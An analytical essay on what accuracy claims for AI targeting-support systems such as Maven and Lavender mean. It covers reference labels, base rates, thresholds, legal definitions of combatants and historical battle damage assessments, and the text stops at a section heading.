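# Missing Ground Truth in Combat Targeting and What AI Accuracy Figures Mean

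## What does it mean to call a targeting system accurate?

An AI decision-support system for targeting is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for the people who decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas one by a support system does harm only if a person believes and acts on it.

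Most of the public argument concerns systems used by the United States and Israel. The United States uses Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and applies computer vision to drone, satellite and other imagery. Israel's military has reportedly used Lavender, which scores residents of Gaza by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures. The Israeli military calls Lavender a database. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that what outsiders know of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

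To measure a targeting system's accuracy, evaluators compare its outputs with a list of right answers and count how often the two agree. Ideally, those answers would be the ground truth, meaning the actual facts, such as whether a certain man was a fighter. Evaluators usually have only reference labels, which stand in for the truth and can be wrong. An analyst's judgement is one example. Wrong labels hardly matter with photographs of cats, since anyone can look again, but they matter a good deal in war, and how much depends on which part of an attack the accuracy figure describes.

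### From detection to damage check

Armed forces divide the targeting process differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several national doctrines into four phases. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) has six, and the phase in which forces carry out the attack contains six further steps. In general, people find a possible target, identify it, estimate the civilian harm an attack would cause, approve the attack, carry it out and assess the result. The steps overlap, and under time pressure some happen at almost the same time.

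AI is used from the start of the targeting process. In Maven Smart System, computer-vision models search live drone or satellite footage and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. Software that searches for people uses other data. Lavender, according to Wood and colleagues, gives each person a score based on phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address.

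The next step is positive identification, a term that can mean establishing what a target is or establishing whether anyone may attack it. The US Joint Chiefs use the first meaning, defining it as identification based on observing and analysing a target's characteristics by eye, by electronic signals or by other physical means. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, uses the second, describing it as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. In the American sequence, staff take up the legal question later, when they validate the target against the law of war and the rules of engagement.

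Staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike will cause, before a commander approves or refuses the strike. The Israeli military says its models generate such estimates, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence institute. Maven Smart System lets its user compare the aircraft and weapons within reach of a target by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped choose weapons during the 2026 war.

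Battle damage assessment follows the strike. In American practice, the first check confirms that the weapon hit and gives an early estimate of the damage. A fuller assessment, which includes harm to civilians, comes later. Models can help sift the intelligence at this stage too. This step is the most important one for accuracy figures because it is the natural place to learn whether earlier model outputs were right. Sylvia argues that militaries should feed the results back into their models, which will otherwise repeat their errors.

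Much of the published praise for these systems concerns speed. CSIS credits Maven Smart System with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. It also cites an exercise series in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure output and staffing, and the number of targets struck would be the same whether one in a hundred or one in five was wrong.

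### Four claims that share a word

People use "accurate" for at least four claims about a strike, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for the rest.

In its oldest use, "accurate" means that a weapon lands where its crew aimed it. Engineers can measure this on a test range by firing at a marked point and recording the misses. Guided bombs do well by this standard, and armed forces often cite them in reply to criticism over civilian deaths. Sylvia answers that "precision does not equate to discrimination". The 2,000-pound GBU-31 bomb is precise when it carries its guidance kit, but Sylvia puts its lethal radius at hundreds of metres.

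A description of an object is accurate if the object is what the system or analyst says it is, and still is when the weapon arrives. People were misidentifying objects long before AI was used in targeting. The New York Times obtained the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in its air war in the Middle East since 2014. One military review found that an "object" seen before a strike was "a person of small stature", that is, a child, who died.

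Claims about a person's status, such as Lavender's scores, are harder to verify. A system can correctly recognise an adult man on camera without establishing whether he belongs to an armed group. That depends on how the law defines membership and on his affiliations or conduct, which may not be visible from the air.

Finally, a collateral damage estimate is accurate if the harm turns out as forecast. The estimate can be wrong even when the bomb hits the correct house and the man inside is the fighter staff were looking for, because his neighbours may be visiting unexpectedly.

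A strike can therefore be badly mistaken even when the bomb lands exactly where it was aimed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. It killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The published accounts describe an out-of-date target record and do not mention a missile going off course. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese digest of American press reports, the US military had classed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military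 intelligence database.

Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. All of this comes from what officials told reporters about an internal investigation. As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings and planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

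If the accounts hold, the missile hit the site its crew aimed at, but the description of that site was false. The false description would presumably have made the forecast of civilian harm wrong too, since a forecast for a military compound would not account for classrooms. Minab also illustrates why ground truth and reference labels need separate names. A test using the military's own database as the reference would have counted "military facility" as the right answer for that site.

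### One system, several percentages

A single system has several accuracy figures, even when the scorer knows for certain who is a fighter. Suppose a system searches a population of 1,000 men, of whom 50 are fighters. It marks 60 men as targets, and 45 of them are fighters.

| | Fighters | Not fighters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Not marked | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

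Overall accuracy is the share of all the men whom the system sorts correctly. It is right about 45 fighters and 935 others, or 980 out of 1,000, which is 98 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of marked men who are fighters, 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent. The other 15 marked men are false positives. Sensitivity is the share of all fighters whom the system marks, 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of men who are not fighters whom it leaves unmarked, 935 out of 950, or 98.4 per cent.

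The 98 per cent is the most impressive figure but the least informative. A system that marked nobody would be right about all 950 men who are not fighters and would score 95 per cent without finding a single target. A commander worried about fighters slipping away will care about sensitivity, while a man on the list, or a lawyer reviewing it, will care about positive predictive value, which is 75 per cent here because one marked man in four is not a fighter. A spokesperson could truthfully call this system either 98 or 90 per cent accurate, so the 90 per cent reported for Lavender means little until one knows what it is a percentage of.

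The share of real targets in the population is the base rate, 5 per cent in this example. It affects positive predictive value more than most people expect. If the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is run on 10,000 men of whom only 50 are fighters, it still finds 45 of them but now also marks about 157 men who are not fighters. Positive predictive value drops to about 22 per cent, while overall accuracy rises to 98.4 per cent. In a group of 1,000 men of whom half are fighters, about 98 per cent of the marks are right, but overall accuracy falls to 94 per cent. So a figure that testers obtain on men already under suspicion does not carry over to a whole city.

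Many of these systems produce a score or a degree of certainty, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a person or object counts as a target. The middle row below shows the system already described. The other two rows show invented results for the same software and the same 1,000 men under a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Men marked | Fighters among them | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
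|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 29 | 97% | 58% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Original | 60 | 45 | 75% | 90% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Loose | 120 | 49 | 41% | 98% | 92.5% | 92.8% |

The system has nearly the same overall accuracy under the strict threshold as under the original one, but it makes different mistakes. Under the strict threshold it wrongly marks one man and misses 21 fighters, while under the original it wrongly marks 15 men and misses five fighters. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding which mistakes to accept, and commanders can change it from one week to the next without changing the software. Sylvia warns that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

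The arithmetic so far has assumed that somebody knows which 50 men are fighters. For some tasks, testers can come close to knowing the right answers. The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we’d better think about its limitations* explains that testers show a system that looks for soldiers data they already know includes soldiers of a particular country. Even then, no accuracy figure is standard, because the result depends on the data, the design and the difficulty of the task. For a man in a city under bombardment, the scorer has no known answer to check against and relies on an intelligence file or an analyst's opinion, which has its own errors.

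To interpret an accuracy figure for a targeting system, a reader therefore has to know which measure it reports, what population the testers ran the system on, and how many real targets that population included. The reader also has to know what counted as a correct answer, since "armed man", "member of Hamas" and "person whom the law allows a soldier to attack" are different things, and a system can be right about one and wrong about another. Finally, the reader needs to know who decided the right answers used as reference labels, what evidence they relied on, and what threshold the testers used when they counted the results.

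## Who counts as a combatant, and can the answer be checked?

Whether a man is a combatant depends partly on facts, such as what he does for an armed group and how often, and partly on a legal judgement about which of those facts matter. Two analysts can therefore agree on everything a man did last year and still label him differently. The term "combatant" strictly applies only in wars between states, but most writers on targeting also use it for members of irregular groups whom the law allows an enemy to attack.

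A state's soldiers are easy to identify because domestic law determines who belongs to the army and uniforms make membership visible. Law and uniforms seldom identify the members of armed groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its 2009 guidance on who may be attacked that people usually join such groups by taking up a job for them. Their ties to the group may rest on personal choice, forced recruitment, clan or family.

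### The narrow test and the broad one

Under the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, nobody may attack civilians directly "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties don't define "direct part". The ICRC proposes that an act must meet three conditions. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. A civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for an attack takes a direct part, even if the aircraft leaves the next day, but one who drives bombs from a factory to a storehouse does not. Civilians who take part only occasionally are protected again after each hostile act, an effect lawyers call the revolving door.

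Members of an organised armed group do not regain protection between hostile acts, so the enemy may attack them at any time. The decisive question is therefore who counts as a member. The ICRC's test is whether a person has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. Under this test, recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians, as do people who make or smuggle weapons without a specific operation in view, even if they are indispensable to the group.

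The ICRC's guidance does not bind states, and the United States and Israel both use broader criteria for who counts. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which Maddocks (2024) analyses in *A Living Document*, a person may count as a member of an armed group for doing tasks like those of an army's support troops. Possible signs of membership include holding a rank, using the group's safe houses and travelling along its secret routes. People who never joined but give the group substantial support may count as "constructively part of the group".

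Israel's position has shifted. In 2006 its Supreme Court treated members of armed groups as civilians who lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, though it read "direct part" more widely than the ICRC later did. In a 2015 report on the 2014 Gaza war, the government claimed the right to attack members of organised armed groups for their membership alone. *Targeting the Targeted Killings Case* (Shereshevsky, 2018) points out that this includes the armed wing's cook, driver and lawyer. The government applied the rule to Hamas's military wing and certain other bodies, such as the Naval Police, but not to everyone in Hamas.

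The main argument for the broad approach is equality. An army's logistics officer is a lawful target while doing paperwork, so it seems odd that a group's full-time bomb-maker should be safe. Maddocks, a former British Army lawyer who teaches at West Point, finds this persuasive but thinks the American list of signs is far too loose. People who live under an armed group's rule may have to use its guesthouses and roads. Several of the signs also come from court cases about whom the United States could detain at Guantánamo Bay, and a state may lawfully detain some people whom it may not lawfully kill. Shereshevsky doubts the equality argument because the states that rely on it deny captured fighters the prisoner-of-war status and immunity from prosecution that soldiers get.

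This dispute remains open, so anyone who scores a system on finding "combatants" has to choose between the tests.

### What happens when nobody is sure

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who cannot tell whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. The United States never ratified the protocol. From 2015, the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that customary law included any presumption of civilian status, on the ground that such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. A footnote adds that courtroom rules of evidence do not apply in combat.

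In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), two West Point law professors object that the new wording goes beyond the treaty. Article 50 applies only once there is doubt, and Britain reads it as covering only "substantial doubt", whereas the American presumption applies from the start of every decision. They worry that this will make soldiers hesitate. According to the ICRC, how much doubt is too much depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to either side. So a commander with an hour to spare and one under fire could lawfully reach different conclusions from the same intelligence.

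The presumption of civilian status governs how to treat a person when there is doubt, but it does not establish whether that person is a civilian. A data set that labelled every doubtful man "civilian" would therefore mislabel some fighters.

Government policy also affects who may be targeted. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that military lawyers review the intelligence before a planned American strike to decide whether the person is a lawful combatant. It also reports that the Trump administration has widened the range of people US forces may target. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of weakening legal oversight by removing senior military lawyers. If "approved target" is the reference label, such changes can alter the labels even when the law stays the same.

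### Five men in one town

An armed movement with its own police, rescue service and fighting wing controls a hypothetical town. The movement's enemy is interested in five of the residents.

The police officer directs traffic and breaks up brawls. The enemy's intelligence service has classed the whole police force as an armed group because some units have fought. The civil defence worker digs survivors out of bombed houses and is on the movement's payroll. The unpaid helper has never joined anything, but he carries food and ammunition between the fighters' stores, though not for any particular operation. The former member fought for years, left two years ago and now keeps a shop, but he has never publicly renounced the movement. The off-duty fighter belongs to a rocket crew and is asleep at home.

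Suppose that software searching for links to the movement marks four of them and misses only the shopkeeper, who has a new phone and new friends.

| | Narrow test | Broad test | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Civilian | Target | Marked |
| Civil defence worker | Civilian | Civilian | Marked |
| Unpaid helper | Civilian | Target | Marked |
| Former member | Civilian | Target | Not marked |
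| Off-duty fighter | Target | Target | Marked |

The narrow column follows the ICRC's guidance. Under it, keeping order is not part of hostilities, general supply work is only indirect participation, and a man who has physically left the group and returned to civilian life regains his protection. The fighter has a continuous combat function even when asleep.

The broad column applies the membership approach in one plausible way, and a lawyer could contest parts of it. The police officer is a target only if the enemy is right to class his whole force as an armed group, as Israel did with the Naval Police. The helper does work that an army would give to its supply troops. That may be enough to make him a target under the American manual, but under Israel's approach he might not be one, because he is not a member.

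Under the American manual, a former member of an armed group must have "unambiguously ceased" to belong, and the burden is on him to show it. The passage of time helps him only alongside other signs that he has left. One accepted sign is an oath of loyalty to the government, but Maddocks observes that taking one is hardly practicable for someone still living under the group's control.

The civil defence worker is a civilian under both tests, and the treaty also specifically protects people in his job. The software marks him because a payroll and a contact list are evidence of affiliation, but affiliation is not the legal test. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott imagines a crude model of this sort, which looks for men of fighting age with a connection to anybody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Elliott writes that killing someone based on that output alone would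 be reckless and criminal.

Positive predictive value is 25 per cent under the narrow test, which counts one of the four marked men as a target, and 75 per cent under the broad test, which counts three. Overall accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent, but sensitivity falls from 100 to 75 per cent because the shopkeeper now counts as a target whom the software missed. The software and the men are the same under both tests. The figures differ because the scorer changed the definition, which raised the base rate from one in five to four in five.

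A government that counts more people as members will tend to get a higher positive predictive value from the same list of names. This can happen without anyone cheating, because an analyst who sincerely believes that supply runners are lawful targets will count a supply runner on the list as a success. The same ambiguity can enter earlier, when developers choose the known members from whom a system learns. Journalists' sources have criticised Lavender on this point.

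### Evidence that could settle a man's status

Once a scorer has chosen a test, someone still has to find out what each man did. The ICRC accepts as evidence visible signs, such as uniforms and certain weapons, and repeated fighting that suggests a lasting role, though better evidence is sometimes available.

A captured roster is the closest equivalent to an army's personnel file, but it may be years out of date, list aliases, or include men a commander invented to collect their pay. Common names lead to false matches. Even a genuine, current entry proves that a man enrolled but not what he did. Enrolment is nearly enough to count him as a combatant under the broad test, but under the narrow test the scorer must also establish whether he fired rockets or kept the accounts.

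An admission is direct evidence, but people have reasons to make false ones. Young men boast, and prisoners may say whatever they think will end an interrogation. Even a true admission of "membership" may refer to the movement's political wing.

Notices that armed groups publish to honour their dead are evidence of who belonged to the group, but they can be wrong in both directions. A group may claim a popular local figure or a fighter's relative to lengthen its list of martyrs, and the family may welcome the standing or the pension that follows. The group may also keep quiet about a fighter whose death would reveal something to the enemy. Lists that the attacker compiles, such as Israel's list of dead fighters, raise a different worry, because the compilers are assessing the results of their own side's attacks.

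Capture followed by a trial or a status hearing offers the best chance of finding out whether a man was a combatant. Investigators can question him, search his phone and confront him with witnesses, and he can answer. Under Additional Protocol I, a captured person who took part in hostilities and claims to be a prisoner of war keeps that status until a competent tribunal rules. Articles of War contrasts this with the battlefield, where soldiers decide in haste and without a tribunal.

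Courts reviewing detention often decide a wider question than whether soldiers could lawfully have attacked the detainee. In 2008 Israel's Supreme Court accepted the detention of people who had taken only an indirect part in hostilities. An American court found that staying in an al-Qaeda guesthouse was "overwhelming" evidence of being part of al-Qaeda. Anyone who scores every lawful detainee as a correctly identified target would therefore count too many successes.

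The dead are harder to classify than the captured. A dead man cannot explain why his number was in a commander's phone. The explosion that killed him may have destroyed his own phone and papers. Someone may have taken his weapon before investigators reached the site, or he may never have had one. Relatives may have reasons to deny that he fought, or to insist that he did. Every Casualty Counts' *Combatant status* explains continuous combat function for casualty recorders who want to use legal categories. To apply it to a dead man, they need to know his lasting role, and a rifle beside his body is weak evidence of that.

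Captivity also makes it possible to correct a mistaken label. If the evidence against a prisoner turns out to be weak, a lawyer can demand his release, and the release is then a sign of the mistake. When the person is dead, there is no release to demand, so the original label can stand for years untested. A scorer can't simply apply the error rate among prisoners to the dead, because troops capture people they can reach, often after a search or a firefight, whereas air strikes tend to kill people no soldier has seen up close.

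### Reasonable at the time

The law judges a commander by what a reasonable person could have known about the target, rather than by the truth about it. The ICRC describes this knowledge as information that is practically available and that the commander can reasonably regard as reliable. The Israeli military applies the same idea to civilian harm. It told the Guardian that commanders judge whether expected harm is proportionate on the information they have before a strike, "and naturally not on the basis of its results in hindsight".

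This rule is easy to defend as a way of assigning blame. Without it, a careful officer deceived by a false informant would be as guilty as one who never checked. The rule also means that a commander who bombs a house without any inquiry cannot later argue in defence that the man inside was a fighter.

The rule does not excuse every mistake, either. Commanders must take all feasible precautions to verify a target, and they remain responsible for judging whether their intelligence is reliable. Natali Gbele's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) applies these duties to the strike on the Iranian school. Journalists identified the building as civilian from public sources, so it is difficult to argue that the US military could not have done so. Gbele concludes that the duty to verify now extends to the reliability of any AI system that shaped the intelligence.

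The hindsight rule leaves a serious gap in measuring accuracy, though, because an investigator can find that a commander acted reasonably and close the case without learning who the dead man was. The IDF says it examines "exceptional incidents" thoroughly, but an inquiry into whether anyone broke the law can properly end once it finds that the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Armed forces may choose to look further, but the rule doesn't require them to.

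A strike can thus be lawful and still be a false positive. An evaluator who takes "the review found no violation" to mean "the target was correct" will count that false positive as a success. This inference is also circular, because the reviewer judged the strike by the same intelligence file that led to it.

### Enemy unless proved otherwise

Officials have sometimes gone further and counted the dead as enemies by default. The best-known account is The New York Times' *Secret ‘Kill List’ Tests Obama’s Principles* (2012), on drone strikes under President Obama. In it, several administration officials described a counting method that in effect treated all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, highlighted the story's report that some officials were so uneasy about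 this "false accounting" that they complained to the White House.

The method reverses the presumption in Article 50, under which a man whose status is in doubt is considered a civilian. If a strike kills him, he is counted as an enemy in the statistics, although nobody has learned anything new about him.

When reporters asked about the method in May 2012, the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, replied that the president's first priority was protecting the United States and its citizens, according to Voice of America (2012). A year later, the White House issued a direct denial in a fact sheet on its policy for strikes outside active war zones. It stated that men of military age may be non-combatants and that officials did not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. The two accounts might be reconcilable, since the practice may have changed in between, or officials may have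 described the same practice differently. The records remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell.

The denial did not cover Afghanistan, which was an active war zone. US special operations forces ran Operation Haymaker there, a campaign against Taliban and al-Qaeda figures in the north-east. In October 2015 The Intercept, an American news site, published leaked military documents about the campaign in a series, *The Drone Papers*. The campaign's air strikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, of whom 35 were the intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of those killed were not the intended targets.

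The documents record such people as "enemy killed in action" even when they were not the intended target. The person who leaked the documents told The Intercept that the label stayed unless evidence emerged that the dead man had not been a fighter. That explanation comes from one anonymous source. The Pentagon, the White House and US Special Operations Command declined to comment.

The 35 intended targets made up less than 18 per cent of the dead in the Haymaker figures. A man travelling with a Taliban commander may well be a fighter too, and the documents do not settle how many were, so they do not support many readers' conclusion that nine in ten of the dead were civilians. If the intelligence was right about all 35 targets, the share of fighters among the dead could be anywhere between the targets' share and 100 per cent. An evaluator who relied on the military's labels would have put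 it close to 100 per cent whoever the dead were, because the label required no evidence beyond a man's death in the strike.

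## How do militaries learn what a strike hit?

After a strike, commanders mostly want to know whether they need to strike again. Battle damage assessment, the check on what a strike hit and with what effect, exists largely to answer that question. Staff can usually answer it without finding out who died.

### Physical, functional and system damage

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* divides battle damage assessment into three parts. In a physical damage assessment, analysts estimate what blast, fragments and fire did to the target from what they can see or infer. In a functional damage assessment, they estimate how well the target can still do its job and how long the enemy would need to repair or replace it. In a target system assessment, they look at the wider network the target belonged to, such as an air defence system or a fuel supply.

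Physical damage, functional damage and the effect on the wider system can differ a good deal. A bomb that wrecks the transformers outside a power station may leave most of the buildings standing, so the physical damage is light. If new transformers take a year to arrive, the functional damage is severe. The effect on the electricity network may still be small, because engineers can bring in power from elsewhere.

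The earliest report on a strike often relies on one source, such as the crew's account or the aircraft's video. Later reports add other intelligence, and the system assessment comes last. Analysts rate the target's condition on a scale from no damage to destroyed, and separately rate their confidence as "confirmed", "probable" or "possible". A spokesperson who counts every target marked "destroyed", whatever the confidence, will announce a larger number than one who counts only confirmed cases.

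An analyst can complete a damage assessment without asking whether the target belonged on the list. If a bomb flattens the house at the planned coordinates, "destroyed, confirmed" is a correct entry even if staff mistook a shopkeeper for a rocket engineer.

### What each source can show

Suppose an aircraft bombs a two-storey house at three in the morning because a suspect's phone was there the evening before.

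Video from the aircraft shows whether the bomb hit the house, and perhaps whether anyone ran out. Dust and smoke soon block the view, and the crew may have to leave. A camera in the nose of a missile stops transmitting on impact. Analysts also have to interpret what they see. A second explosion may have come from stored ammunition or a gas cylinder.

A satellite can photograph the site by the morning after a strike, and analysts can compare the picture with an older one. They may see that a roof has collapsed, but not who was under it. Satellite pictures can also make damage look smaller than it is, since a bomb with a delayed fuse may leave only a hole in the roof and gut the rooms below.

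Intercepted calls are better evidence of who died. In +972 Magazine's *‘We killed a little boy, but it was within the rules’*, three former Israeli intelligence soldiers describe listening to relatives' phones after strikes in earlier Gaza operations, waiting for one to tell another that somebody had died. One of the soldiers, who served until 2011, had to confirm a strike on a Hamas man that also killed the small boy beside him. She confirmed it when she heard a woman say that the child was dead. Such calls are strong evidence of a death, though families can be mistaken in the first hours or may know that someone is listening. They are poor evidence of whether the dead person was a fighter, because a grieving mother has no reason to mention it. A phone that goes silent is weaker evidence than a call, because the bomb may have crushed it or its owner may have switched it off.

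People on the ground can learn the most. Soldiers, inspectors, rescue workers and reporters can dig, count bodies, examine fragments and question the neighbours. But they usually arrive after somebody has towed away the wreckage or buried the dead, and witnesses may have reasons to mislead them. In the example, they might establish that the suspect died in the house but not whether he was a combatant.

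### Three claims that someone checked later

In the summer of 1941, British bomber crews returning from Germany reported that they had attacked their targets. D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared those reports with more than 600 photographs that the bombers had taken as they released their bombs in June and July. Of the crews who reported attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was one in ten over the industrial Ruhr, two in five under a full moon, and one in fifteen on moonless nights.

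This was a generous definition of success, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles. The count also left out crews who admitted they had not found the target. Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, objected that so few accurate crews could not have caused the damage Germany was known to have suffered. But reports of that damage were also hard to check, while the photographs did not depend on what the crews believed. Most of the crews had been sincere, but they were navigating in the dark over a blacked-out country and bombed what they took to be the target.

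Fifty years later, in the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted the trucks from which Iraq launched Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 of these mobile launchers, and special forces claimed more. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any of them. Its researchers had access to wartime intelligence and strike records, as well as what UN weapons inspectors later learned in Iraq. They concluded that the crews had generally hit something, but that most or all of these targets were decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on a sensor.

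The survey did not rule out that aircraft destroyed a few launchers. The missing physical damage also does not prove that the hunt was useless. Iraq fired fewer missiles after the opening phase of the war, perhaps because its crews had to keep hiding, although the rate rose again near the end. Someone who assessed the whole missile force by its rate of fire could therefore have reported some success, even though the count of destroyed launchers was almost entirely wrong.

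The dispute over Kosovo is harder to settle. NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days in 1999. As the campaign ended, General Henry Shelton, the senior American officer, gave provisional totals for destroyed equipment. A NATO team reviewed the claims that summer, and the alliance published lower totals in September. In May 2000, *Newsweek* reported much smaller numbers from a US Air Force survey team that had searched Kosovo by helicopter and on foot.

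| | Shelton, June 1999 | NATO review, September 1999 | Ground survey, as *Newsweek* reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

The NATO review and the ground survey used different rules. The reviewers accepted a pilot's claim if other evidence supported it, such as cockpit video, satellite pictures or a witness. The survey investigators counted the wrecks they could find. NATO and the Pentagon explained the gap by saying that Yugoslav troops had removed damaged vehicles to repair them or hide their losses. Critics pointed to decoys, including guns Yugoslav soldiers had built from logs and old truck wheels.

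Both explanations are plausible, and the figures are consistent with either. Searchers found wrecks equal to 15 per cent of the tanks in NATO's count but only 5 per cent of the guns and mortars. The difference could arise because guns and mortars are easier to haul away than burnt-out tanks, or because they are easier to fake. The wrecks set a minimum for the losses. Whether NATO's higher total is right depends on how often a flash on a video meant a destroyed gun, and the investigators could no longer inspect most of those guns on the ground.

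### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard. Staff had watched the driver for hours and believed he was carrying a bomb for the Afghan branch of Islamic State. US Central Command announced that it had removed an imminent threat and cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign that the car had held explosives. Three days later General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous".

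The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Reporters from The New York Times visited the courtyard, interviewed his relatives and colleagues, and obtained security camera footage from his office that showed him and others loading containers of water into the car. Weapons experts who studied pictures of the scene for the newspaper found no sign of a second large blast, which would have knocked down walls. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. On 17 September, a week after the newspaper published its findings, General Kenneth McKenzie of Central Command admitted that the strike was a mistake.

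The missile hit the car its crew had aimed at, so a report on physical damage would have been entirely correct. The misreading of the second explosion was more serious, because officials used it to confirm the identification that had led them to strike. Analysts who already believe that a car contains a bomb tend to interpret an explosion as evidence of one.

According to records that The New York Times later obtained, military analysts had concluded within about three hours that the strike had killed at least three children. But it took outsiders on the ground to establish who Ahmadi was. They had evidence that few strikes leave within reach, because he died in a capital city full of journalists, in front of relatives who survived, and his employer had a camera.

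### Iran's nuclear sites

Nobody from outside Iran has been able to make a similar visit to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. American aircraft dropped their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and missiles struck a third site at Isfahan. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. Within days, journalists obtained a preliminary assessment in which analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, judged with low confidence that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by months. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, replied that the strikes had destroyed several key facilities, which Iran would need years to rebuild. In July the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years.

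Anyone with satellite pictures could see the craters. The assessments differed mainly over functional damage and damage to the programme as a whole, which depended on what had happened to the machinery under the rock and how fast Iran could replace it.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could settle part of this, but Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that by 19 November 2026 Iran had still not let them back into the bombed sites. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, attributes this to the lack of an agreed procedure for inspecting sites under wartime conditions, according to the Iranian state media outlet Press TV (*Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). Nuclear facilities were also attacked in the war that began in February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog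 chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), so inspectors who got in now might struggle to tell which campaign caused which damage.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the 2025 campaign "destroyed or badly damaged" all the enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, according to PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). A forecast that Iran would be enriching again at those sites within months therefore looks wrong so far. However, Iran may have chosen not to rebuild, and the renewed bombing would have interrupted any repairs.

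The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. That estimate dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had declared the remaining Isfahan plant only the day before the bombing. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. "Obliterated" may be close to the truth for some of the buildings, but nobody outside Iran can check whether it is true of Iran's ability to make a bomb. The lack of an answer after 17 months is not evidence for either side.

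### The checks that Israel reportedly dropped in Gaza

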